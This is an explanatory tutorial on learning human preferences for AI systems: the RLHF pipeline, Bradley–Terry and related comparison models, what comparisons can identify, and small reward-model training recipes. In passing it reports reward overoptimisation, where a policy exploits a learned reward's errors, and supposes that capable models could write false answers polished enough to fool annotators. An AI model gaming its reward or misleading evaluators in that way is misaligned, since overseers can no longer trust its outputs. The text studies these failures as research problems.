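# Learning human preferences from feedback, and how to study it at small scale

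## What is preference learning, and why study it at small scale?

Preference learning trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. Usually, someone compares two responses to the same request and marks the better one. A training procedure turns many such choices into a scoring function, then adjusts the system until its responses score well. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to make ChatGPT.

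People use preference learning when they can recognize a good result but cannot write a formula for it. A chess program can earn one point for a win and nothing for a loss, but no such rule exists for a clear explanation. Suppose someone asks a language model why the sky is blue, and the model produces two responses. The plain one reads: "Sunlight is a mix of colours. Air scatters the blue part much more than the red, so blue light reaches you from all over the sky." The technical one reads: "Molecules far smaller than the wavelength scatter light with an intensity proportional to the inverse fourth power of that wavelength." Both are true, but a ten-year-old would pick the plain response and a physics student might pick the technical one. Each could choose within seconds, even though they couldn't write an equation that scores explanations in general.

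Researchers have tried formulas anyway. The usual one for summaries is ROUGE, which measures how much wording a summary shares with a human-written reference. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) compared ROUGE with the judgments of annotators, the people who judge responses. ROUGE agreed with them about 57% of the time on summaries from models trained only to imitate examples. On the better summaries from models trained on human comparisons, agreement fell to about 50%, no better than chance.

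### The pipeline

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a vast body of text. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model produced George W. Bush's name and then continued with unrelated web text about internet gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on prompts paired with good responses, which teaches it to answer.

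Researchers call the model being trained a policy. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to each possible response. A reward is a number that rates how good a response is. In reinforcement learning, the policy produces responses, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-reward responses more likely. RLHF combines these in four steps.

1. Sample responses. The policy, usually fresh from supervised fine-tuning, generates two or more responses to each prompt, such as the plain and the technical account of the sky.
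2. Collect comparisons. An annotator reads both and marks one as better. The prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response together make a preference pair. "Chosen" means better than the alternative and nothing more; as Lambert points out, both responses may be wrong and the pair can still be useful.
3. Fit a reward model. This is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that produces a single score. Training pushes the chosen response's score above the rejected one's, on the assumption (the Bradley–Terry model) that the chance of choosing a response is a logistic function of the difference in scores.
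4. Optimise the policy. The policy writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's responses have moved from where they started, keeps it near the kind of text on which the reward model learned.

The cycle can then repeat with responses from the improved policy. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes this loop, though most of its comparisons came from policies whose only fine-tuning was supervised.

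A reward model saves human effort, because a policy may need feedback on far more behaviour than any person could watch. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained programs to play video games and move simulated robots while people judged less than 1% of what the programs did. The learned reward provided feedback on the rest. But the policy then optimises an estimate of what people like, and that estimate has errors.

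Some methods skip part of the pipeline. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward-model score, without changing the policy. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, with no separate reward model.

### Kinds of feedback

Comparisons are only one way for a person to tell a model something. The table applies six kinds of feedback to the sky prompt.

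| Kind | What the annotator does | What it costs | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Writes a good explanation | The most time, and the skill to write well | One complete example of good behaviour, with no sign of what to avoid |
| Comparison | Picks the plain or the technical response | Reading both | Which is better, but not why |
| Rating | Scores one response from 1 to 5 | One reading, and the effort of keeping a steady scale | Roughly how good it is, if a 4 means the same each time |
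| Thumbs up or down | Clicks a button | Almost nothing | A single bit, from users who bother to click |
| Edit | Rewrites the technical response for a child | Reading and some writing | Where the fault lies and what would mend it |
| Written critique | Notes that the response is correct but assumes physics | More time than a comparison | The reason behind the judgement |

Comparisons became the standard because judging a behaviour is easier than producing it. A person may not know how to move the joints of a simulated robot with a non-human body, yet still recognise when it moves well. Christiano and colleagues also found that people could give comparisons more easily than numerical scores in some domains, and that comparisons were just as useful for learning. Ratings are often turned into comparisons too. For example, UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, pairs a highly rated response with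 a lower-rated one to the same prompt.

Feedback that is easier to give can be less informative. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) measured how fast each kind of feedback narrows down an unknown reward in small grid mazes. Demonstrations were most informative at the start, when almost nothing was known, and comparisons were better later, for fine adjustment. Ouyang and colleagues used the same order with language models, starting with demonstrations and then moving to comparisons. But this order does not always hold. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) constructs a simple environment in which a demonstrator can choose any option while a comparison offers only two, and changing a few parameters changes which kind of feedback is more informative.

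In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test of six kinds of simulated feedback in ten control and driving tasks. Descriptive feedback, which scores a type of situation and action instead of one stretch of behaviour, generally gave the best results, though demonstrations worked best for a swimming robot. The feedback came from programs with access to the true reward, so the ranking doesn't account for how hard each kind would be for a person to give.

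Written critiques carry much finer detail than comparisons and take only about three times as long, according to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey. But a paragraph of criticism cannot be used to train a reward model as directly as a chosen and a rejected response can. In a 2026 lecture, *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert says that nearly everyone still trains on pairs and keeps ratings as supplementary data.

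### A short history

In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a way to measure things that no instrument could measure, such as the strength of an attitude. His law of comparative judgment places items on a scale according to how often people judge one to exceed another. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the paired-comparison model that most reward models still use.

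Reinforcement learning researchers began using human judgement much later. In an early system called TAMER, a person scored a program's actions one by one, and the program learned to predict the scores. Christiano and colleagues had people compare short video clips instead, and replaced the simple predictors with deep neural networks. About an hour of a person's time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied the method to text.

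Stiennon and colleagues then collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and used them to train a policy with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Annotators preferred its summaries to the human-written references 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate the references, the figure was 43%.

Ouyang and colleagues extended the task from summaries to all kinds of instructions. They hired 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts for demonstrations, 33,000 for comparisons and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Annotators preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues caution that the model follows the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly the contractors and researchers, rather than "human values" at large. Later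 that year, OpenAI trained ChatGPT by the same method, with small changes to the data collection.

### Preference learning in 2026

For a while after ChatGPT's release, RLHF was nearly synonymous with all the training a model receives after pretraining. It is now one of several parts of that training. When a program can check the answer to a task, it often supplies the reward, by comparing a final number with the known solution or by running tests on code. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, advises making tasks checkable whenever possible. A program returns the same score every time and uses very little compute, while a learned reward is an approximation with errors that a policy can exploit. The guide acknowledges that most open-ended helpfulness cannot be checked this way.

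Rubrics handle some of the cases in between. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes them as explicit criteria for quality, which a language model checks and combines into one reward, so the result depends heavily on that model's judgement. For the sky prompt, a program could check that the response contains the word "scatter", and a rubric could require that it explain every technical term. A reader might still strongly prefer one of two explanations that pass both tests.

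Comparisons matter most for that remainder, which includes tone, clarity, taste, and the choice between two acceptable responses. Training recipes tend to combine both kinds of reward. According to Lambert's textbook, Tülu 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, was trained on about a million preference pairs and then on about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. The final training stage of DeepSeek R1, the Chinese model that made automatically checked rewards popular, combined those rewards with preference reward models. For the newest commercial models, the share of preference data that comes from people rather than other AI systems is not public.

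### Small scale, and the argument for it

Small-scale research needs only one or a few processors. It uses models of up to about 8 billion parameters, toy environments such as grid mazes, or existing reward models with no new training. Large laboratories use far more computation. Lambert reports that single experimental runs in research on scaling reinforcement learning take between 10,000 and 100,000 hours of processor time, and even the lower figure would keep one processor busy for more than a year. Models with fewer than 8 billion parameters can also require a lot of computation. Stiennon and colleagues used about 320 processor-days to train a policy of 6.7 billion parameters, plus thousands of hours of annotators' time. The expense ruled out a control they wanted, a model trained on an equivalent amount of high-quality human demonstrations. Less expensive experiments make it easier to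 include such controls and to repeat runs.

The low cost of small experiments helps only if small systems fail in the same ways as large ones. The argument that they often do starts with where the failures arise.

Several problems in preference learning don't require a large model. Some come from the data. If annotators favour longer explanations of the sky even when the extra sentences add nothing, any reward model that fits their choices well will score longer explanations higher, whatever its size. Others come from the statistical model. If half the annotators are children and half are physicists, a single score per response blends their preferences and represents neither group. Adding parameters doesn't fix this, because the score is still one number. Still others come from optimisation, because a policy that moves towards high-scoring responses will find good ones but also ones that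 the reward model overrates, and it will find more of the overrated ones the harder it searches.

Stiennon and colleagues saw two such failures in models that now count as small. They had people make minimal edits to improve summaries, then compared the two versions. Other people preferred the improved version 84.1% of the time, and the reward model with 6.7 billion parameters scored it higher 82.8% of the time. When the edit made the summary shorter, these rates fell to 76.4% for people and 62.6% for the reward model. Annotators were slightly biased towards longer summaries, and the reward model was much more so. The second failure, called overoptimisation, appeared in a separate test with an earlier reward model. Light optimisation against it improved the summaries, but heavier optimisation made them worse, until the reward was negatively correlated with the annotators' judgement.

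Other evidence suggests that not all small-scale findings carry over to larger models. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million pairs taken from votes on a public question-and-answer site. With more data, models of every size got better at detecting deliberately flawed responses. Larger models also improved on more of the tests of recognizing correct answers in subjects such as mathematics and coding, while smaller ones improved little or not at all. Agreement with subjective preferences showed no trend with model size. A small reward model that misses a mathematical error may therefore have a weakness that a larger one lacks, while a finding about taste is more likely to hold at larger scale.

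Small experiments can also miss a failure. Stiennon and colleagues expected more capable systems to make mistakes that are subtler and harder to spot. A small policy may never write a false answer polished enough to fool an annotator, and an experiment with that policy would then not reveal the problem.

The argument for small scale therefore has to be tested separately for each failure. A researcher can measure the same failure at 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, holding the data and optimisation strength fixed, and see whether it stays level, shrinks or grows. If the failure shrinks steadily over that range, it gives little reason to warn about a model a hundred times larger.

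## What can comparisons reveal about what people want?

Suppose 100 annotators compare the plain and technical accounts of why the sky is blue, and 73 choose the plain one. The Bradley–Terry model turns such choices into scores, and its form limits how we can interpret them.

### From choices to scores

Bradley–Terry gives every response a positive strength, and each response wins in proportion to its strength. If the plain account has strength 2.7 and the technical one has strength 1, the plain account wins 2.7 times out of 3.7, or 73% of the time. The score r is the logarithm of the strength, so it can take any value, positive or negative. In terms of scores, the formula becomes

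$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \sigma(d)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

where σ is the logistic function. Only the gap between the scores matters. A gap of 0 predicts a 50% preference, a gap of 1 predicts 73%, a gap of 2 predicts 88% and a gap of 3 predicts 95%. Each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable. For a prompt x, a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the log-likelihood adds up one term per comparison:

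$$\ell(r) = \sum_{k} \log \sigma\big(r(x_k,y_k^{+}) - r(x_k,y_k^{-})\big)$$

For the sky pair with gap d, the log-likelihood is 73 log σ(d) + 27 log(1 − σ(d)). Its slope is 73 − 100σ(d), which reaches zero when σ(d) = 0.73, so the best gap is log(73/27), or 0.99. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that fitting scores this way is ordinary logistic regression. The input for each comparison is a list with +1 for one response, −1 for the other and 0 everywhere else, and the coefficients are the scores. A reward model replaces the list of coefficients with a neural network that computes a score from the text, so it can also score responses that nobody has compared.

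If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the scores in each pair differ by 1. A and C then differ by 2, so the model predicts that A beats C 88% of the time. If annotators choose A over C only 75% of the time, no set of scores fits all three results.

A gap also measures how reliably people choose one response, which can differ from how much the choice matters to them. The gap is 4.6 if 99 of 100 annotators reject a response for a trivial spelling mistake, but only 0.2 if they split 55 to 45 over a serious question. *ResponseRank* (2025) tries to recover the strength of preferences by also ranking the comparisons from weakest preference to strongest.

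### Scores have no zero point

Adding 5 to the scores of both sky responses does not change the gap between them, the predicted preference or the likelihood. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so we can add a different constant to the scores for each prompt and these three quantities will still stay the same. Comparisons therefore cannot determine a response's absolute score.

A score of 3 on the sky prompt and 1 on a question about tax doesn't mean that the first response is better. The comparisons also don't justify a rule such as "accept anything above 2". *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives this limitation as a reason to look beyond Bradley–Terry. A trained network produces a definite number for each response, but its architecture and training determine the constant.

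Many uses of a reward model don't need the constant. Best-of-n sampling compares responses to one prompt, so the constant cancels. It also cancels when comparing two policies' average scores, provided both are scored on the same prompts. In principle, the constant doesn't affect reinforcement learning either, because it shifts the reward of every response to a prompt equally.

The same freedom can appear within a single prompt. If annotators compare A with B and C with D, but never compare across the two pairs, you can add any constant to the scores of both C and D and they will fit the data equally well. The data therefore can't show whether A is better than C. *ResponseRank* similarly concludes that a reward model's scores are comparable only between responses, or features of responses, that are connected by similar training comparisons.

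### What a dataset encodes

The derivation so far assumed that true scores exist. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) starts from the data instead. For each prompt and each pair of responses, it takes the fraction of comparisons that each response wins. If the plain account beats the technical one in 70 rows of a dataset and loses in 30, the dataset encodes a preference of 0.7 for the plain account. These fractions are all the information a dataset contains about preferences, and it contains none about pairs that never appear.

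Bradley–Terry can represent the fractions exactly when the odds for every pair equal a ratio of two positive numbers, one for each response. One way to guarantee this is to draw the winner and the loser independently for each prompt. A response's correct score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its share of winners to its share of losers. Suppose plain accounts make up 60% of winners and 20% of losers, while technical accounts make up 10% of winners and 30% of losers. The scores are log 3 and log ⅓, a gap of 2.2, so the plain account should win 90% of comparisons between the two.

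Pukdee and colleagues suggest checking datasets for this independence. A dataset fails the check if people write each chosen response by editing the rejected one, because the two texts then depend on each other. But failing the check is only a warning. When a policy samples two responses and an annotator picks one, the winner and loser are usually dependent, yet the choices may still follow Bradley–Terry perfectly.

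When Bradley–Terry cannot represent the preferences, training finds the closest Bradley–Terry approximation, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often. This follows from a proof by Pukdee and colleagues that the training loss equals a constant plus the average KL divergence between the true and predicted preference for each pair. They tested this on artificial data for which the same scores were the best fit whether or not the preferences followed the model. With 131,072 comparisons, the fitted scores approached those targets in both cases. The average error in predicted preferences fell to 2.8 percentage points when the model was correct, but was still 6.6 points when it was wrong, because more data cannot remove the part of the error that comes from the model.

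The amount of data needed for a good fit depends on two properties. The first is the margin, the true gap between two items' scores, because a small estimation error can reverse the order of two items if the gap is narrow but not if it is wide. Pukdee and colleagues derive an accuracy bound in which halving the margin quadruples the error term. They confirmed the margin's effect with 16 artificial items by spacing the scores evenly without changing their order. This raised accuracy most when there were few comparisons, and mainly on the pairs with the closest scores.

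The second is connectivity, which measures whether the comparisons can separate candidate scoring functions that disagree on the test responses. If two functions agree on every pair in the dataset but disagree elsewhere, connectivity is zero and more of the same data will not help. In the artificial tests, connectivity was low when the rejected responses were nearly all bad or nearly all good. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy.

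Pukdee and colleagues also trained a single linear layer on text representations from an unchanged 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets. They tested every version on UltraFeedback prompts, with labels from an existing reward model.

| Training data | Learned margin | Connectivity to the test data (×10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |
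| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |

SHP gives higher accuracy than the two datasets that emphasize safety more, even though its margin is smaller, which fits the idea that its comparisons cover the test material better. But margin and connectivity don't fully explain the results. PKU-SafeRLHF is lower than HH-RLHF on both, yet its accuracy is about the same. UltraFeedback also has an advantage because the test uses the same kind of prompts as its own.

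### When preferences run in a circle

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. Bradley–Terry can't represent this cycle, because A would have to score above B, B above C and C above A. If every pair is compared equally often, each response wins half of its comparisons overall, so the best fit gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. Its loss is log 2, or 0.693 per comparison. A table of the three percentages would have a loss of 0.611. The difference, 0.082, is the KL divergence in the result by Pukdee and colleagues.

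Unequal sampling makes the fit misleading as well as uninformative. If annotators compare A with B ten times as often as either of the other pairs, the best fit ranks A first, C second and B third. This ranking comes entirely from the researchers' choice to sample one pair more often. The fit predicts that A beats B 67% of the time, which is nearly right, but it also predicts that A beats C and that C beats B, each 59% of the time, when the true figure for both is 30%.

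Pooled comparisons can form a cycle even when each annotator is consistent. For example, a third of annotators might rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, a third might rank them B, C, A, and a third might rank them C, A, B. Two thirds of annotators then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

Ten responses form 45 pairs, and annotators could in principle have a different preference for each pair. Bradley–Terry instead gives each response a score, and because the zero point is arbitrary, only nine numbers are free to vary, as a count by Fang and colleagues implies. This also helps Bradley–Terry work with sparse data, because nine numbers are much easier to estimate than 45.

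### Alternatives to Bradley–Terry

Thurstone's older model differs from Bradley–Terry only in how it treats noise. In both, each reading of a response gives an impression equal to its true score plus a random error, and the annotator chooses the response with the stronger impression. The errors follow a normal distribution in Thurstone's model and the skewed Gumbel distribution in Bradley–Terry. In practice the two models are hard to tell apart. If A beats B and B beats C 73% of the time each, Thurstone's model predicts that A beats C 89% of the time, against 88% for Bradley–Terry. Neither model allows cycles. Fang and colleagues show that a broad family of models based on score gaps has a property called strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if A beats B and B beats C at least half the time each, A beats C at least as often as the larger of those two rates.

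The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to rankings of three or more responses. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: the annotator picks a favourite, then a favourite from the rest, and so on. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the first response comes top 67% of the time. The second then beats the third 73% of the time, so the full ranking has a probability of 49%. The model uses the whole ranking, but it assumes that adding a response never changes the relative odds of the others. Suppose people are evenly split between the plain and the technical account, and someone adds a near copy of the plain one. The model predicts that each of the three gets a third of the first places, but the two plain versions would probably share the half that the original had.

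Standard Bradley–Terry also cannot represent a judgment of "about the same". The Rao–Kupper model adds a threshold that the perceived gap must exceed for a response to win. With a threshold of 0.5, two equally good responses each win 38% of the time and tie 24% of the time. When their scores differ by 1, ties fall to 20%. The Davidson model makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two strengths, and *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) derives versions of both models for DPO.

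It is less clear whether a reward model needs to predict how often ties occur. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) argues that this matters for football but not for training a policy, which needs only the general trend of preferences. It instead treats a tie as one level of a graded label. The training data must still include some clear preferences, because a model trained only on ties can fit them all by giving every response the same score. Evidence from people is also scarce. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) had no human preference data with ties to test on.

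Another approach replaces the single score with a probability for each rating on a fixed scale. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* computes the chance that a rating drawn for one response exceeds a rating drawn for the other. Suppose half of readers would rate the technical account 5 and the other half 1, while everyone would rate the plain account 3. Each account wins half the time, so Bradley–Terry gives them equal scores. The rating distributions still distinguish the divisive technical account from the mediocre plain one.

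This alone does not restore the missing zero. Stretching or squeezing the scale without changing the order of the ratings leaves every comparison the same, so comparisons can't determine what a 3 means. The method sets that meaning with extra labels that mark responses as good, normal or bad. Adding those labels changed average benchmark accuracy by less than one percentage point for models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, so the main reason to use them is that they make scores easier to interpret.

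### Models that allow cycles

The most direct way to represent cycles is to have a model read both responses together and predict the winner. This can fit any pattern, but comparing every pair among 64 responses takes 2,016 readings. The General Preference Model in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) needs only 64, because it reads each response once and gives it a vector. The preference score for two responses depends on the angle from one vector to the other, so swapping the responses reverses its sign. In two dimensions, three vectors of length 0.99 spaced 120 degrees apart reproduce the 70% cycle. Bradley–Terry is the special case in which one coordinate is the score and the other is a constant.

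Zhang and colleagues built four artificial datasets with cyclic preferences, such as honesty over truthfulness, truthfulness over helpfulness, and helpfulness over honesty. Their vector model predicted every choice correctly, while Bradley–Terry predicted between 50% and 63% of them. On RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, the vector model raised the average score from 74.9% to 82.3% with a 2-billion-parameter base model, and from 90.6% to 91.9% with an 8-billion-parameter one.

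These results don't show that real preferences often form cycles. RewardBench consists of separate chosen and rejected pairs, which a single score could order correctly, so the gain must come from something else, perhaps easier training. The gain was also much smaller with the larger base model. Zhang and colleagues then used the 2-billion-parameter versions to train policies for three rounds with an existing algorithm. The policy trained on vectors won 45.6% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo, against 42.1% for the one trained on scores. But its responses were longer, and after a correction for length it won 36.1%, against 40.0% for the policy trained on scores.

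However, the vector model can't always represent a response that beats every member of a cycle. In two dimensions, an arrow beats only the arrows in the half-circle to one side of it. The arrows in a cycle go all the way round, so no fourth arrow can beat A, B and C. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that more dimensions help in particular cases, but that for any fixed number of dimensions, some cycle leaves no room for an overall winner. They add an ordinary score gap to the vector term, so that the score can lift one response above the rest while the vectors represent the cycle. With a 2-billion-parameter base, the combination improved on the earlier models by up to about one percentage point on RewardBench 2, a later version of the test.

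Giving up a single score also complicates training. When preferences form a cycle, no response in it is best, so the policy has no such score to maximise. Methods for this case look for a mix of responses that no other mix beats on average.

### Do people judge the reward or the decision?

It is less obvious what people compare when they watch two stretches of behaviour, from a robot or an agent that works through many steps, than when they read two responses to one prompt, each a single act. Christiano and colleagues, like most researchers since, assumed that people add up the reward in each stretch and choose between the totals according to the Bradley–Terry formula.

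In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) object that a clip's total reward ignores where the behaviour leads. One clip shows a car speeding towards a wall it hasn't yet hit. Another shows a car scraping a wall but avoiding a crash. The first clip has the higher total because only the second car has touched the wall, but most viewers would presumably prefer the second clip.

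They propose that people judge regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best available decisions. When actions have predictable effects,

$$\text{regret} = V(\text{start}) - \big(\text{reward collected} + V(\text{end})\big)$$

where V is the most reward obtainable from a position onwards. Take a van five steps from its goal, with each step costing 1. Two steps towards the goal collect −2 and leave a value of −3, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. Two steps away also collect −2 but leave a value of −7, giving a regret of 4. The summed-reward model predicts an even split between the clips. The regret model predicts that 98% of people choose the van that approaches its goal.

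Knox and colleagues tested both models on 1,812 preferences from 50 people, who watched a van make deliveries on a 10-by-10 grid. The participants first learned what each event was worth in dollars. Guessing gave a prediction loss of 0.69, summed reward gave 0.62 and regret gave 0.57. When preferences were scarce, rewards learned with the regret model produced near-optimal driving more often than those learned with the summed-reward model. With more data both models always reached that level, though regret usually kept a small lead. This modest advantage was found in one simple task, where people knew the rewards and could largely tell good driving from bad. Regret is a less natural assumption when annotators can't recognise the best decision.

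*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) finds that if people judge by regret but a researcher fits a model that assumes they judge by summed reward, the learned number is the optimal advantage rather than a reward. The optimal advantage measures how much worse an action is than the best one available.

Later experiments suggest that people have no fixed rule. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) brought participants' choices close to either model by showing them the relevant totals or training them to use one rule. Changing only the wording of the question had weaker effects, which were significant only in some settings. When people were trained in one task and asked to apply the rule in another, their choices did not conform to a single model, possibly because of fatigue. Annotators'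 comparisons therefore depend partly on how they are instructed. The choice between models matters little for most language-model training, because each response counts as one step and the models largely coincide. It matters more for agents when annotators judge many steps at once.

### Which rewards can comparisons identify?

Even unlimited data from perfectly modelled annotators may fit several reward functions. Comparisons don't fix the zero point of the reward, and for behaviour over time, this can change what the policy does. Suppose people compare clips of equal length by summed reward, and each step towards a goal has a reward of −1. Adding 2 to the reward of every step changes no comparison, but each step now has a reward of 1, so the best policy avoids the goal and keeps moving forever. Knox and colleagues found that assuming people judge by summed reward led to very bad results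 in such tasks without a workaround. They also proved that judgements based on regret always identify the best policies.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) reaches a more favourable result for summed reward by allowing more comparisons. If people can compare any two stretches of behaviour, including one step with no steps at all, their choices determine the reward of every possible step. Taking no steps earns zero, which supplies the missing reference point. If people compare only whole runs from the start, some ambiguity returns. For example, the reward function could add a bonus when the policy reaches a position and take it back when the policy leaves. Such changes, called potential shaping, do not alter which policy is best.

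Both results depend on annotators making mistakes. Comparisons from an annotator who always picks the higher total reveal only the order of the totals, but if the annotator errs more often when totals are close, the error rate also reveals the size of the gaps. In an example from Knox and colleagues, a safe action earns 0, and a gamble has an even chance of winning some amount or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking only if the prize exceeds 10. A perfectly consistent annotator ranks winning above safety and safety above losing whether the prize is 9 or 11, so we can't tell from the comparisons which action is better.

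In theory, an annotator's mistakes reveal the size of their preferences, but the theory assumes infinite data. Under Bradley–Terry, an annotator would wrongly prefer safety to a prize of 9 about once in 8,100 comparisons, and to a prize of 11 about once in 60,000. Ordinary datasets are too small to distinguish those rates. The method also works only if the errors follow the assumed curve, and Skalse and colleagues warn that many other kinds of noise don't provide the same information about the size of preferences.

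A reward that is good enough in one environment may also fail in another. Skalse and colleagues consider rewards that depend on where an action leads. The rewards of individual outcomes can vary without affecting regret, or anything else computed from the expected value of each action, as long as their average stays the same. If the chances of those outcomes then change, the learned reward for the affected actions could be almost anything. Regret judgements can therefore identify the best policy in the environment where people gave them, but still leave the reward undetermined once the same actions have different effects.

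## How is a reward model built and trained?

A reward model usually starts as a language model, because a model that can explain why the sky is blue already represents much of what the explanation means.

### One training step

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a list of numbers for each one, its hidden state. Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, uses 2,048 numbers per token. Its output layer turns them into a probability for every possible next token. To build a reward model, a researcher replaces that layer with a "head", which in the simplest case multiplies each of the 2,048 numbers by a weight and adds up the results:

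$$r(x,y) = w \cdot h_{\text{last}}$$

Here h_last is the hidden state of the response's last token. Each hidden state depends only on the text up to its own token, so only the last one can reflect the whole response.

Suppose the annotator chose the plain account of the sky. The program joins the prompt to the plain response, runs the text through the model and gets a score of, say, 0.2. It does the same with the technical response and gets 0.5. The gap is −0.3, so the model gives the annotator's choice a probability of 43%, and the loss, −log σ(−0.3), is 0.85. The program then calculates how to change each weight, in the head and in the language model beneath it, to raise the first score and lower the second. These changes are proportional to one minus the predicted probability, which is 0.57 here. With a gap of 3 it would be only 0.05, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly by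 a wide margin have little influence. The program averages the changes over a batch of pairs, adjusts the weights slightly and moves on to the next batch.

A reward model can lower this loss by learning any consistent difference between chosen and rejected texts, even an accident of formatting. In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found such a difference in the 80,000 pairs released with *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024). In about 30% of the dataset, every rejected response contained a special marker that the chosen ones lacked. A model could learn to spot the marker and ignore the content, so Chen and colleagues removed those pairs before training.

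### A small published recipe

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained small reward models on different amounts of data. They used these settings for the largest dataset:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Base model | Qwen3 with 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters, pretrained only |
| Prompts | 1,000 opening messages from a public chatbot comparison site |
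| Responses | 600 per prompt from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, grouped into 300 separate pairs |
| Labels | The choices of an existing 70-billion-parameter reward model |
| What is trained | The whole model and a linear head |
| Batch | 600 comparisons, covering two prompts |
| Length of training | One pass over 300,000 comparisons, or 500 updates |
| Optimiser | AdamW, constant learning rate of 10⁻⁵, weight decay of 0.001 |
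| Longest text | 4,096 tokens |

The weights, their gradients and the optimiser's records take about 18 bytes per parameter at the numerical precision used. That comes to 11 gigabytes for the smallest model and 72 for the largest, plus the memory needed to process the text. The smallest therefore fits on a good consumer graphics card, while the largest nearly fills an 80-gigabyte data-centre processor. Preparing the data also takes a lot of computation, because it involves generating 600,000 responses and scoring them with a much larger model, but using a public preference dataset avoids this work.

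### Choosing the settings

The choice of base model makes a large difference to a reward model's score. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports training about 120 reward models with different base models, data and settings. With the same data, the best reward model built on the pretrained-only version of Llama 3.1 8B averaged 64.9 on the paper's test, against 72.8 for the instruction-tuned version. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the scores were 68.2 and 73.3. Instruction-tuned models are therefore a sensible default, though a reward model also inherits values from its base. Training an 8-billion-parameter model took 64 processor-hours per pass over the data, which is less than three days on one Nvidia H100 data-centre processor.

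Most recipes make only one pass over the training data. The loss for a pair keeps falling as the gap between the two scores grows, so repeated passes make the model more certain of the recorded choice, even when another annotator might have chosen differently. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, found a much higher loss on held-out pairs after more than one pass. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) also reports that one pass worked best for reward models, although two sometimes helped in the *RewardBench 2* experiments.

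The learning rate sets the size of each update to the model's weights. Aouad and colleagues found that anything from 2×10⁻⁶ to 4×10⁻⁵ worked in early trials. They then tried two candidate rates on 75,000 comparisons and kept the one with the lower loss on 512 held-out pairs, a procedure that takes little compute to copy. Larger models usually need lower rates. In the *RewardBench 2* experiments, an 8-billion-parameter model trained for one pass at 3×10⁻⁶ scored 60.0 on average, against 57.2 at 1×10⁻⁶ and 55.6 at 2×10⁻⁵.

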